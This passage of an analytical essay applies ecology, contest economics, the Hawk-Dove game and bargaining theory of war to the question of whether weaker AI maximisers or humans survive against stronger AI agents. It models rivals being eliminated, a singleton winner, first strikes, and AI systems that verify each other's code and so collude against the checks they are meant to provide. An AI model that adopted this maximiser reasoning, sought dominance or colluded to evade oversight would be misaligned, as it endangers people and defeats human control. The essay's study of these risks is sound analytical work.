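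If one species dies out, the exclusion principle looks confirmed, and if both survive, a defender can always reply that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. Hardin admits that this is circular. He concludes that facts cannot prove or disprove the principle by itself, and that scientists can test only the larger theory to which it belongs. He compares it to Newton's first law, which cannot be tested by itself either because no body is free of external forces. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in the same journal, objected that there was little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated, and that such a "trite maxim" might lead people to neglect important evidence.

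The no-protection claim has the same weakness if "sufficiently stronger" means whatever it takes to eliminate the other agent. The R* rule is less vulnerable to this because ecologists can measure what each species needs before the contest begins. But measurement does not always make the winner predictable. The ecologist Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some conditions which one varied, even though Park and his collaborators kept the conditions as constant as they could.

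Ecologists have since identified several mechanisms that let competitors coexist, and they sort these into two kinds. The first kind makes the competitors closer in strength. In the example above, raising the weaker species' capacity from 95 to 99 would let it survive a coefficient of up to 0.99. At full overlap, however, greater equality only delays the weaker competitor's elimination, as it does for Hardin's depositors. Stable coexistence depends on the second kind, which makes each species limit its own growth more than its competitor's, so that a species does better when it becomes rare.

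In the simplest case, a weaker competitor survives because each species is limited by something different. *P. caudatum*, which died out beside *P. aurelia*, survived when Gause grew it with a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. Two species of phytoplankton may also be able to coexist if one runs short of nitrogen first and the other of phosphorus. Even light may be more than one resource, because species differ in how well they absorb each colour. In the experiments of Huisman and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of the light that passed through the cultures of *Chlorella* and *Microcystis* was green, compared with 60 per cent for *Aphanizomenon*, which absorbs green light better. *Chlorella* still displaced *Aphanizomenon*,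 so a species that has a resource partly to itself does not always survive.

Changing conditions can also help competitors coexist. Desert plants whose seeds germinate in different years compete mostly with their own kind, and they survive the bad years as seeds in the ground. Two species can live on a single fluctuating resource if one does best when it is abundant, the other does best when it is scarce, and each tends to create the conditions that suit the other. Self-limitation may also come from outside the species, for example when predators concentrate on whichever prey is most common. In some places, competition may hardly matter. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, pointed to the Arctic, where the physical environment is often so harsh that it overrides competition, and related plants with extremely similar needs frequently grow side by side.

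The number of resources does not set a firm limit on the number of survivors either. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a mathematical model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. Earlier attempts to prove that each species needs its own resource had all assumed that growth rates depend linearly on resources, which Armstrong and McGehee considered very restrictive. Their result shows that such coexistence is mathematically possible, but does not by itself explain coexistence in any actual lake.

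### Can a maximiser find its own niche?

If competition between maximisers works like competition between species, a maximiser's utility function can affect its survival by affecting what it needs. Suppose a maximiser that values only sandcastles shares a world with a much stronger paperclip maximiser. The sandcastle maximiser needs sand and water, which the paperclip maximiser may have little use for, so it could survive as *P. caudatum* survived beside *P. bursaria*. A thumbtack maximiser would be in more danger because it also needs metal.

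Instrumental convergence, however, makes some overlap in resource needs likely. Both the sandcastle maximiser and the paperclip maximiser need energy, and if one is 1,000 times as strong as the other, even a slight overlap may be enough for it to drive the other out.

Taking little from the stronger competitor doesn't protect the weaker one either. The condition for the weaker one's survival, K₂ > α₂₁K₁, includes the stronger one's effect on it but not its effect on the stronger one. If the capacities are again 95 and 100, and the stronger agent uses everything the weaker one needs, the weaker agent dies out even if it takes nothing from the stronger.

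A niche may also be less secure against a maximiser than against another species. *P. aurelia* could not switch to specialising in yeast, however much was left in the tube. A paperclip maximiser with unlimited wants can use almost any matter or energy. For instance, it might turn sand into silicon for computer chips and use the chips to plan better paperclip factories. The sandcastle maximiser's sand is safe only while collecting it would lose the paperclip maximiser more paperclips than it gained, and better technology could reduce that loss.

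Unlimited wants also weaken self-limitation. Members of a species get in each other's way, which leaves some room for competitors, but copies of a paperclip maximiser can divide up the work and avoid wasting resources competing with each other. A maximiser with limited wants would leave more room. If it wanted exactly 1,000 paperclips, it would have little use for another tonne of steel once it had made them, though it might still take the steel in case it had to replace some.

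Maximisers might redesign themselves much faster than species evolve, which could help either side. The paperclip maximiser could learn to use its neighbour's resources within days. But the sandcastle maximiser could switch to a different source of energy, learn to use less, or copy its rival's methods. Hardin's poorer depositor loses everything because the other's tiny advantage never changes. If both agents can improve quickly, a small advantage might not last long enough to matter, but a large one could decide the outcome before the weaker agent could adapt.

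The analogy also depends on how agents acquire resources. In Gause's tubes, both species fed from a common supply that he renewed every day, and both had to replace the animals he removed. An agent that owns a mine doesn't have to compete for its steel every day. If its machines are durable and it can defend the mine, it may survive for a long time beside a rival that could make far more out of the same ore. To displace it, the rival would first have to gain control of the mine, which would depend less on how efficiently the rival uses steel than on how well it fights.

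## When does fighting leave only one survivor?

An agent that owns a mine and a rival that wants it must both decide how much of their resources to devote to fighting. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Hirshleifer examined when rivals can keep competing this way indefinitely and when the arrangement collapses. By anarchy he means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Such a system can be stable, which distinguishes it from chaos. His examples include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, gold miners fighting off claim jumpers in California, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

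### Effort, decisiveness and survival

Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Steel that goes into weapons makes no paperclips, but it can win or protect a larger share of what both sides want. A formula that turns fighting efforts into shares is called a contest success function. If the two efforts are F₁ and F₂, the commonest version is:

share of side 1 = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

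The exponent m, called the decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in fighting effort increases a side's share. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes one way to derive the formula, in which each side's effort is multiplied by a random amount of luck and the higher result wins. The higher m is, the less luck affects the outcome.

Suppose one side puts in twice as much effort as the other:

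| Decisiveness (m) | Share of the side with effort 2 | Share of the side with effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

Whether the weaker side survives depends on its viability minimum, the smallest amount of resources on which it can continue to exist. If it needs 25 per cent of the prize and its rival exerts twice as much effort, it survives at m = 1 and dies at m = 2, with the threshold at about m = 1.6. The threshold falls to about 0.48 if the rival exerts ten times as much effort, and to about 0.16 if it exerts a thousand times as much. As with the competition coefficients in ecology, no fixed advantage counts as "sufficiently stronger", because a rival twice as strong may eliminate the weaker side in one kind of contest while a rival ten times as strong may fail to do so in another.

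Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the formula can also give each side's chance of winning the whole prize. In such a contest at m = 1, the weaker side in the table has a one-in-three chance of taking everything and otherwise loses everything. One side always ends up with nothing, and decisiveness affects only which side is likely to lose. Low decisiveness therefore protects a weaker agent only when losing a fight means losing only part of what it has.

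### How advantages grow or shrink

Rivals usually fight more than once, and they can use what they win in one round to fight the next. Suppose two sides stake everything they hold in every round and divide a prize of the same size each time. If one side starts r times as strong as the other, it is rᵐ times as strong after one round. At m = 0.5, an advantage of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.41, then 1.19, then 1.09, and the sides end up nearly equal. At m = 1, it stays at 2 to 1. At m = 2, it grows to 4, then 16, then 256.

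A tiny advantage compounds quickly when m is well above 1. At m = 2, a side that starts 1 per cent stronger is more than three times as strong after seven rounds, so a rival that needs a quarter of the prize to survive is dead by then. After ten rounds, the ratio would be about 27,000 to 1.

The ratio of the two sides' holdings changes in the same way whatever fraction they stake, provided both stake the same fraction. If one side cares less about current production and stakes twice the fraction that the other does, the ratio settles at 2 to 1 when m is 0.5, 16 to 1 when m is 0.8 and 512 to 1 when m is 0.9. At m = 1 it doubles every round without limit. An agent's willingness to fight therefore matters little when decisiveness (m) is low and a great deal as m approaches 1.

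Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if returns to fighting diminish strongly (m is low enough) and incomes exceed the viability minimum.

Equally strong sides can fail to meet the income condition, because fighting uses up resources they could have lived on. Suppose two equal sides together hold resources that would yield 100 units if nobody fought. Each spends the fraction on fighting that maximises its own long-run income, given what the other does. At m = 0.5, each spends a third of its resources on fighting and lives on about 33 units. At m = 0.8, each spends two-thirds and lives on about 17. If each needs 25 units to survive, they can't both survive at m = 0.8.

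When anarchy breaks down, it may give way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy". In amorphy, nobody holds on to resources, and everyone consumes them on the move, as fish do in the open sea. Competition continues, but it works as it did in Gause's tubes.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observes in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, even though the richer side can put in more in total. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) mention Vietnam as a case in which a small nation defeated a larger one.

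We can see how this works in a model from *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005), where everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool and they divide it according to their fighting efforts. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 70 tonnes of steel and a thumbtack maximiser has 30, each tonne not spent on fighting yields one unit of output, either can use any of the output, and m is 1. An extra tonne of weapons is worth as much to the poorer side as to the richer one, because both are fighting over the same pool. Each does best to spend 25 tonnes on weapons, which is five-sixths of the thumbtack maximiser's steel but just over a third of the paperclip maximiser's. They then produce 50 units and get 25 each. The thumbtack maximiser started with 30 per cent of the steel and ends with half the output, though it could have had 30 units if neither had fought.

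The paradox weakens if the poorer side is very poor. With 10 tonnes against 90, the thumbtack maximiser can't spend 25 tonnes on fighting, so it spends all 10. The paperclip maximiser's best reply is to spend about 22 tonnes, which leaves its rival with 32 per cent of the output, less than an equal share but far more than the 10 per cent it started with. If m is 2, the thumbtack maximiser's share falls to 17 per cent. The richer side begins to gain ground only when m rises above about 3, which is the condition Hirshleifer gives for the paradox to fail.

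A rival that fights better is a more serious threat than one that is richer. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, considers two nations disputing a resource that neither owns yet, with m equal to 1. If they fight equally well and the poorer one's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on the war and makes an average net gain of another quarter, however unequal their wealth. If the prize is worth 100 and the poorer nation has only 4, its average net gain is 16 and the richer nation's is 64. But if both have enough resources and one is twice as effective per unit of effort, that nation gains four times as much as the other. According to the notes, the paradox is almost built into the model, which assumes that a much poorer country can be just as good at fighting. A maximiser with better technology will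 probably be both richer and more skilled, so its rival can take much less comfort from the paradox.

An advantage in production alone can be a handicap. In Skaperdas's model, a country that is four times as productive as its neighbour gives up more by making weapons, so at m = 1 it arms half as heavily and ends up with a third of the total. Skaperdas compares this to the repeated conquest of richer, more settled states by the peoples of Central Asia, but warns against taking the result literally. With a more general account of production, the less productive country does not have to be the more powerful one. Wealth also matters again if the two sides dislike risk or produce different goods that they need in combination.

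### Attack, defence and places to hide

So far, equal skill and equal effort have given equal shares. But a defender may have walls or mountains to help it, and an attacker may have the advantage of surprise. Economists allow for this by weighting the two efforts:

defender's share = φ × Dᵐ / [φ × Dᵐ + (1 − φ) × Aᵐ]

D is the defender's effort and A is the attacker's. The weight φ lies between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 favours the defender. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, interpret such a weight as an advantage in military technology or an innate one, such as favourable geography.

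The balance between attack and defence, φ, is separate from decisiveness, m. Suppose φ is 0.8, so that a defender gets four times the attacker's share when both make the same effort. A defender that makes half the attacker's effort then keeps 50 per cent at m = 2, but only 20 per cent at m = 4, with φ unchanged. Strong defences can therefore protect an agent from a somewhat stronger rival, but they help less as decisiveness rises. Even at m = 1, an attacker making a thousand times the defender's effort would leave it with only 0.4 per cent.

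Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because light arms are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst at an intermediate balance, which qualifies the usual view that every shift towards attack makes states worse off. This result is about how well off states are, not whether the weaker one survives.

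The balance between attack and defence may also shift as both sides grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, greater investment by the two sides favours attack at first and defence once investment is high enough. For software, this is plausible if a program has a limited number of flaws, because a defender who searches thoroughly enough can fix almost all of them. If contests between advanced agents follow this pattern, growing capabilities would not necessarily make it easier for one agent to eliminate another.

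A weaker agent may also survive because its rival can't find or reach everything it owns. Under the standard formula, a side that makes no effort loses everything to any opponent that makes even the smallest effort. In his 1989 paper, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which shares depend on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio:

share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + exp[k × (F₂ − F₁)])

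Here k is the decisiveness parameter. This version suits contests where there are refuges, information is imperfect, or the victor can become tired or distracted. A side that surrenders keeps something, because finding and seizing all the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists. Distance may have a similar effect, which would matter for conflict in space.

The alternative also makes the result depend on the scale of the contest. With k at 0.04, a side that puts in 10 units against its rival's 20 gets 40 per cent, but if both sides put in ten times as much, it gets less than 2 per cent.

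It also allows peace and surrender, which the ratio formula rules out. Hirshleifer gives an example in which both sides value the prize at 100 and k is again 0.04. Neither gains by fighting if the other doesn't, so each keeps half. If one side values the prize at 400 instead, it fights with an effort of about 66, and the other does best to surrender, making no effort and keeping 6.7 per cent. The two sides are equally capable and differ only in how much they want the prize, so the content of a utility function can decide how a contest ends. Whether the loser can survive on 6.7 per cent depends on its viability minimum.

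Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that a contest of this kind has exactly one equilibrium, which is peace, submission, insurgency or war.

### A single lasting winner

Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A maximiser that had eliminated all its rivals would be a singleton, but so would a world government formed by agreement among its members. A singleton can also leave weaker agents alive under its control, as in a hierarchy, so a lasting winner need not be the only survivor.

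High decisiveness makes a singleton more likely. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, argues that success in fighting makes further success more likely, so one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. Skaperdas suggests that fighting with the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War was more decisive than fighting with the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that such changes affect the size of political units. He gives no measurements, though, and any estimate of decisiveness for a contest between advanced AI systems would be guesswork.

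When more than two sides compete, power can end up concentrated among a few of them rather than in one. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models families or groups that compete repeatedly for resources and build up power over generations. Their chances of winning depend on differences in power. Closely matched rivals push each other to keep building power. A rival far behind has less reason to try to catch up, and one far ahead has less reason to extend its lead. Depending on which effect is stronger, the society moves towards equality, oligarchy or dictatorship. Equality always becomes unstable once there are enough competitors, and then only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable. However, losers in this model are not eliminated, because even a powerless player keeps a small chance of winning each conflict.

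### Why many animals stop short of killing

Many animals fight over food, territory or mates without trying to kill one another. A stag, for example, often yields to a rival without a fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that this restraint can benefit the individual, so it need not be explained as being for the good of the species. Their argument is now usually presented as the Hawk-Dove game.

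In this game, animals meet in pairs to compete for a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. Suppose an animal gains 4 points by winning the prize and loses 10 if it is injured. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each gets −3 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 2 each on average, if we ignore the time they spend threatening each other.

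Among Doves, a lone Hawk does very well because every opponent gives way. As Hawks become more common, they injure one another more often. If the proportion of Hawks is h, a Hawk gets 4 − 7h on average and a Dove gets 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4, so evolution leads to a population with 40 per cent Hawks, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. Only 16 per cent of encounters are fights between two Hawks. Doves never win a fight, but they survive because Hawks injure one another.

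Real animals can do better than a fixed strategy by judging their opponent first. American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes territorial contests between male damselflies with unequal reserves of fat, which indicate strength. Models of such contests usually predict that each animal will compare its strength with its opponent's and withdraw if it will probably lose. Experiments on various animals have confirmed this, and contests last longest between opponents of nearly equal ability. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, compares these contests with wars between states, which also involve restraint and decisions to give up.

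Animals have less reason for restraint when they have only a few rivals. An animal in a large population gains little from the death of one competitor, because many others remain and share the benefit. With two or three competitors, removing one makes a large difference to those left. *Evolutionary determinants of war (2015)* studies such small groups and finds that evolution favours players who reject some peaceful divisions that self-interested players would accept.

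### When victory costs almost nothing

In the Hawk-Dove game, restraint depends on how harmful an injury is. If the harm falls from 10 to 5, the proportion of Hawks rises from 40 to 80 per cent, and if it falls to 4 or less, everyone becomes a Hawk.

The expected loss from injury may also fall for only one side. Suppose a much stronger agent always wins and expects to lose only 0.1 to injury. It gets 3.9 by attacking an opponent that fights and 4 by attacking one that retreats, compared with 0 and 2 if it behaves like a Dove. It therefore attacks whatever its opponent does, unless an attack would damage something else it values or a bargain would bring it more. The weaker agent does best to retreat. In the original game it loses nothing by retreating, because it can look for food elsewhere. If the stronger agent wants every mine and power station, the weaker one has nowhere else to go and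 is eventually displaced.

Killing a defeated rival may then be worthwhile too. If the rival would come back 20 times and an agent would lose 0.1 each time it drove the rival off, the total loss would be 2. An agent that could kill the rival at a loss of 0.5 would be better off by 1.5. An animal that ran a 30 per cent risk of an injury with a loss of 10 would do better to let the rival go, because the expected loss from injury would be 3.

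The paradox of power also disappears when the difference in skill is large enough. Suppose one side in the contest between nations described above gets a thousand times as much out of each unit of effort. Each side then spends only about 0.1 per cent of the prize's value, because the weaker one has so little to gain by fighting harder. If the weaker side were fiercer and staked everything it had, worth 4 per cent of the prize, the stronger side's best reply would be to spend about 0.6 per cent of the prize, and the weaker side's chance of winning would also be about 0.6 per cent.

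## Why might a stronger agent bargain instead of destroying its rival?

Even a fight that one side is almost certain to win uses up steel, energy and machines that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. If both sides know that fighting will destroy part of what they are fighting over, both should prefer some division of the whole to a fight, so a good explanation of war has to show what stops them from agreeing on one.

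### The range of possible deals

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both want the same 100 tonnes of steel. In a war, the paperclip maximiser has a 90 per cent chance of taking it all, and fighting uses up 5 tonnes on each side. War is worth 85 tonnes on average to the paperclip maximiser (90 − 5) and 5 to the thumbtack maximiser (10 − 5). Any deal that leaves the thumbtack maximiser with between 5 and 15 tonnes is better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it is 10 tonnes wide because war would use up 10 tonnes of steel.

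The upper end of the range is the most that the stronger side will concede:

largest concession = (weaker side's chance of winning × prize) + stronger side's cost of fighting

With a prize of 100, this gives:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Its largest concession |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 5 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

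A stronger agent has no reason to concede anything if it is certain to win without losses. The weaker agent's protection comes from its chance of winning and the losses it can impose, whatever it wants the contested resources for. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. It leaves out far stronger systems because strategic models don't apply when the gap in power is like that between humans and the ants whose hills they step on.

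The weaker side may also get much less than the largest concession its rival would make. If the paperclip maximiser can make one final offer, it needs to offer only slightly more than 5 tonnes. If the thumbtack maximiser would use up 10 tonnes in a war instead of 5, it would gain nothing on average by fighting, and the offer could be close to zero. A weaker agent therefore wants a war to use up much of its rival's resources and little of its own.

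A deal can also leave the weaker agent with too little to survive. Suppose the thumbtack maximiser's viability minimum is 20 tonnes, so 15 tonnes would be useless to it, and the paperclip maximiser won't concede 20. They could hold a lottery that gives the thumbtack maximiser 20 tonnes with a probability of 60 per cent and nothing otherwise. On average it would get 12 tonnes and its rival 88, so both would do better than by fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

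Whichever side lost the draw would have a reason to ignore the result. If the thumbtack maximiser won, its rival would hold 80 tonnes but could expect 85 by attacking. If the thumbtack maximiser lost, it would have nothing but could expect 5 by fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that a prize that can't be divided doesn't explain war by itself, because a lottery would always be better than fighting if the two sides could bind themselves to accept the result.

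### Why bargaining fails

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's work to list the ways expected-utility maximisers can end up fighting even though they would all prefer some other outcome. He believes the list is complete except for a few implausible cases.

One cause of war is private information, meaning facts about an agent's strength or willingness to fight that its rival doesn't know. Suppose the paperclip maximiser doesn't know whether its rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and would accept 5 tonnes, or a 40 per cent chance, and would insist on 35. If it offers 35, it is sure of peace and keeps 65. If it offers 5, it keeps 95 when the rival is weak, but has to fight when the rival is strong and gets an average of 55. The low offer yields more on average whenever the chance that the rival is weak exceeds 25 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent,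 for example, the paperclip maximiser expects 87 tonnes from the low offer, with a 20 per cent risk of war.

A strong rival could announce its strength, but a weak one would gain by making the same announcement. Proving its strength may also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe mere claims and a detailed explanation would have revealed its plans. Private information can even give a weak agent a reason to fight a war it will lose, if other possible attackers then conclude that it is hard to subdue.

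In a commitment problem, both sides would benefit from a deal but at least one would have a reason to break it later. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Agents that meet repeatedly can often enforce a deal by punishing whoever breaks it, but that doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead.

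The same problem arises when striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning is 95 per cent if it strikes first and 80 per cent if its rival does, and that fighting still loses each side 5 tonnes. The paperclip maximiser could expect 90 tonnes from a surprise attack, so it will accept only a deal that leaves its rival at most 10. But the thumbtack maximiser could expect 15 from a surprise attack, so every division tempts at least one of them to attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this large, and thinks they more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

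Clifton adds miscoordination, which Fearon leaves out by assuming that agents will settle on an efficient outcome if one is available. Suppose the thumbtack maximiser binds itself to fight unless it gets 14 tonnes, while the paperclip maximiser simultaneously binds itself to fight unless it keeps 94. Each demand falls within the bargaining range, but they add up to 108 tonnes, so they can't both be met. Each agent could still have chosen sensibly, given what it expected of the other. Agents might also get stuck in mutual hostility that neither can end on its own, or refuse to cooperate because they suspect that the other punishes cooperators, though Clifton considers these cases unlikely.

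Humans avoid some miscoordination through focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a border or a ban on bombing cities. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, which would leave them fewer such limits to share with humans.

### What AI systems might be able to fix

Capable AI systems may be much better than states at proving what they know and what they will do. An AI could let its rival inspect a copy of its system. Clifton suggests that if this would expose a weakness, both sides could make copies that inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. The paperclip maximiser would then learn that its rival had a 40 per cent chance of winning, without learning the rival's battle plan.

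Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make agents reveal it. The strongest agents do so because it makes others give way. Observers then know that any agent still silent is not among the strongest, so the next strongest also gain by revealing their strength, and so on for weaker agents.

Inspection can also solve some commitment problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. The result changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the permitted proofs are long enough, two copies of DupocBot each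 find such a proof and cooperate. Nobody can exploit the program, because it never cooperates without proof that its opponent will too.

In practice, agents may see only part of each other's code or behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which programs had partial information about one another. With greater transparency, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged as successful programs spread.

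Reading unfamiliar code is harder than these constructions suggest. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the best language model tested predicted with up to 88 per cent accuracy whether a short program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Newer models may do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is far too high when a mistake can be fatal. An agent would also have to know that the code it had read controlled its rival's weapons.

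Clifton expects some private information and commitment problems to remain, especially early on. AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or build trustworthy successors. Even if they can build more transparent successors, doing so may take so long that they fall behind their rivals. Very complex agents may also be impossible to summarise, so a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of them.

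Agents could still make incompatible commitments however good their commitment technology was, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining whenever their first demands clash. But partially improving agents' ability to make commitments can do harm, because it also makes threats more credible, and agents may then make and carry out more of them.

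### A deal with tomorrow's winner

Bargaining is hardest when one agent is growing stronger, because it may later be able to ignore a deal it signs today. Suppose the disputed mines produce 100 tonnes of steel a year and both maximisers have a discount factor of 0.9, so all present and future output is worth 1,000 tonnes today. The two are equally strong, each would lose 100 tonnes in a war, and the winner would keep the mines for good. Each can therefore expect 400 tonnes from a war now. But from next year, the paperclip maximiser will have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

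An equal split every year would be worth 500 tonnes to each, so both would prefer it to war. But from next year the paperclip maximiser could get 800 tonnes by fighting, so it can't credibly promise its rival more than the remaining 200, which are worth 180 today. Even if it also gives up all of this year's steel, peace is worth only 280 tonnes to the thumbtack maximiser, which would do better to attack now, while it still has an even chance of winning.

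Inspection would help only if it also made the promise binding, because neither side has misjudged the other or hidden anything. Fearon notes that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack. Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, the shift is worth 320 tonnes and the saving is 200.

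If the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, it could credibly promise 500 tonnes from next year. Together with this year's output, that would be worth 550 tonnes today, more than enough to prevent an attack. Slow growth therefore makes peace easier, but it doesn't preserve the weaker agent's share. If the chance of winning rose by 10 points a year, the thumbtack maximiser might accept a worse deal each year until it was down to 20 tonnes or less, without either side having a reason to fight.

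A concession can change the balance of power between the agents. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because its leaders feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. A thumbtack maximiser that hands over a data centre in exchange for peace may likewise help its rival design better weapons.

A rising agent that wants to avoid an early attack can limit its own growth or share the sources of its strength. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities for this reason, as he expects capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to countries, and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops an AI far more capable than people. A rising maximiser might also bind its future self by changing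 what it wants.

Powell identifies another reason for a strong agent to attack, even if the balance of power is steady. Guarding its mines against a weaker rival year after year may use more steel than eliminating the rival once. An animal may likewise gain by killing a rival that would otherwise keep coming back. The weaker agent could offer to disarm, but the stronger one would have to be confident that its rival would stay disarmed.

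### Coalitions of weaker agents

Weaker agents can impose larger losses if they act together. Suppose a leader has 40 units of strength and three others have 20 each. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the leader has a 67 per cent chance against any one of them but only a 40 per cent chance against all three. (If fighting is more decisive, with m at 2, the figures are 80 and 31 per cent.) By the formula for the largest concession, if the cost of fighting is ignored, the leader would concede up to a third of the prize to a lone opponent and up to 60 per cent to the three together.

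The weaker agents have reason to defend one another. If the leader conquered one of them and took its strength, it would have 60 units against the remaining two's 40 between them, and they would be worse off in every later negotiation. But each would also prefer that the others do the fighting, and each has to worry that if they defeat the leader, an ally might gain the most from dividing what it owned and become the next leader.

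The leader can try to break up the coalition by offering one member a separate deal. If the member accepts and joins the leader in defeating the other two, it will then face a leader that may have absorbed 40 more units and no longer needs its help. A far-sighted member would distrust the offer because of the same commitment problem that makes allies distrust one another. A member that expects the coalition to collapse anyway might still accept, hoping to be eliminated last.

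Agents that could verify one another's code, or combine their utility functions in a common successor, would find it easier to hold a coalition together, but this is not necessarily good for outsiders. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another. Humans can't offer their source code for inspection, so a coalition that relied on verifying code might exclude them.

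Even a large alliance of weak agents may have little chance of defeating the leader. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a hundred agents, each a ten-thousandth as strong as the leader, have about a 1 per cent chance of winning together. Their chance is much lower if greater strength brings a more than proportional advantage.

### How goals change the bargain

Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what an agent stands to gain, so an agent's utility function can widen or narrow the bargaining range. The paperclip maximiser in the first example values every tonne equally. If fighting cost it nothing, it would concede up to 10 tonnes. But if it had no use for more than 60 tonnes, a 90 per cent chance of getting them would be worth 54 tonnes, so it would concede up to 46. Even if its victory were certain, it would have no reason to fight for the other 40. However, even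 a slight suspicion that the thumbtack maximiser might become dangerous could justify an attack.

Aversion to risk makes a stronger agent more willing to bargain when it might lose. For example, fighting might give it a 90 per cent chance of 100 tonnes of steel and otherwise nothing. If it valued steel by the square root of the amount, it would consider the fight no better than 81 tonnes for certain, and would concede up to 19 to avoid it. An agent that liked risk, and valued steel by the square of the amount, would concede only about 5, and neither agent would concede anything if it were certain to win.

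Even when the stronger agent is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it may spare the weaker agent if it values that agent's survival more than the steel needed to sustain it. But if it only counted each tonne the weaker agent held as worth a fifth of a tonne of its own, it would still take everything.

A desire to harm the other side shrinks the range of deals both sides prefer to war from both ends. In the earlier case, where fighting costs each side 5 tonnes, that range runs from 5 to 15. If each agent values a tonne lost by the other half as much as a tonne gained for itself, the range narrows to between about 8.3 and 11.7. If it values the two equally, the only deal left is at 10 tonnes, and neither agent prefers it to war. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but their own. He thinks such extreme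 preferences are unlikely but that milder versions could make every other cause of conflict worse. Training might produce them by accident if it rewards AI systems for beating their opponents, because a system can then gain by harming an opponent even at some loss to itself.

### Would several AI systems fight to the last?

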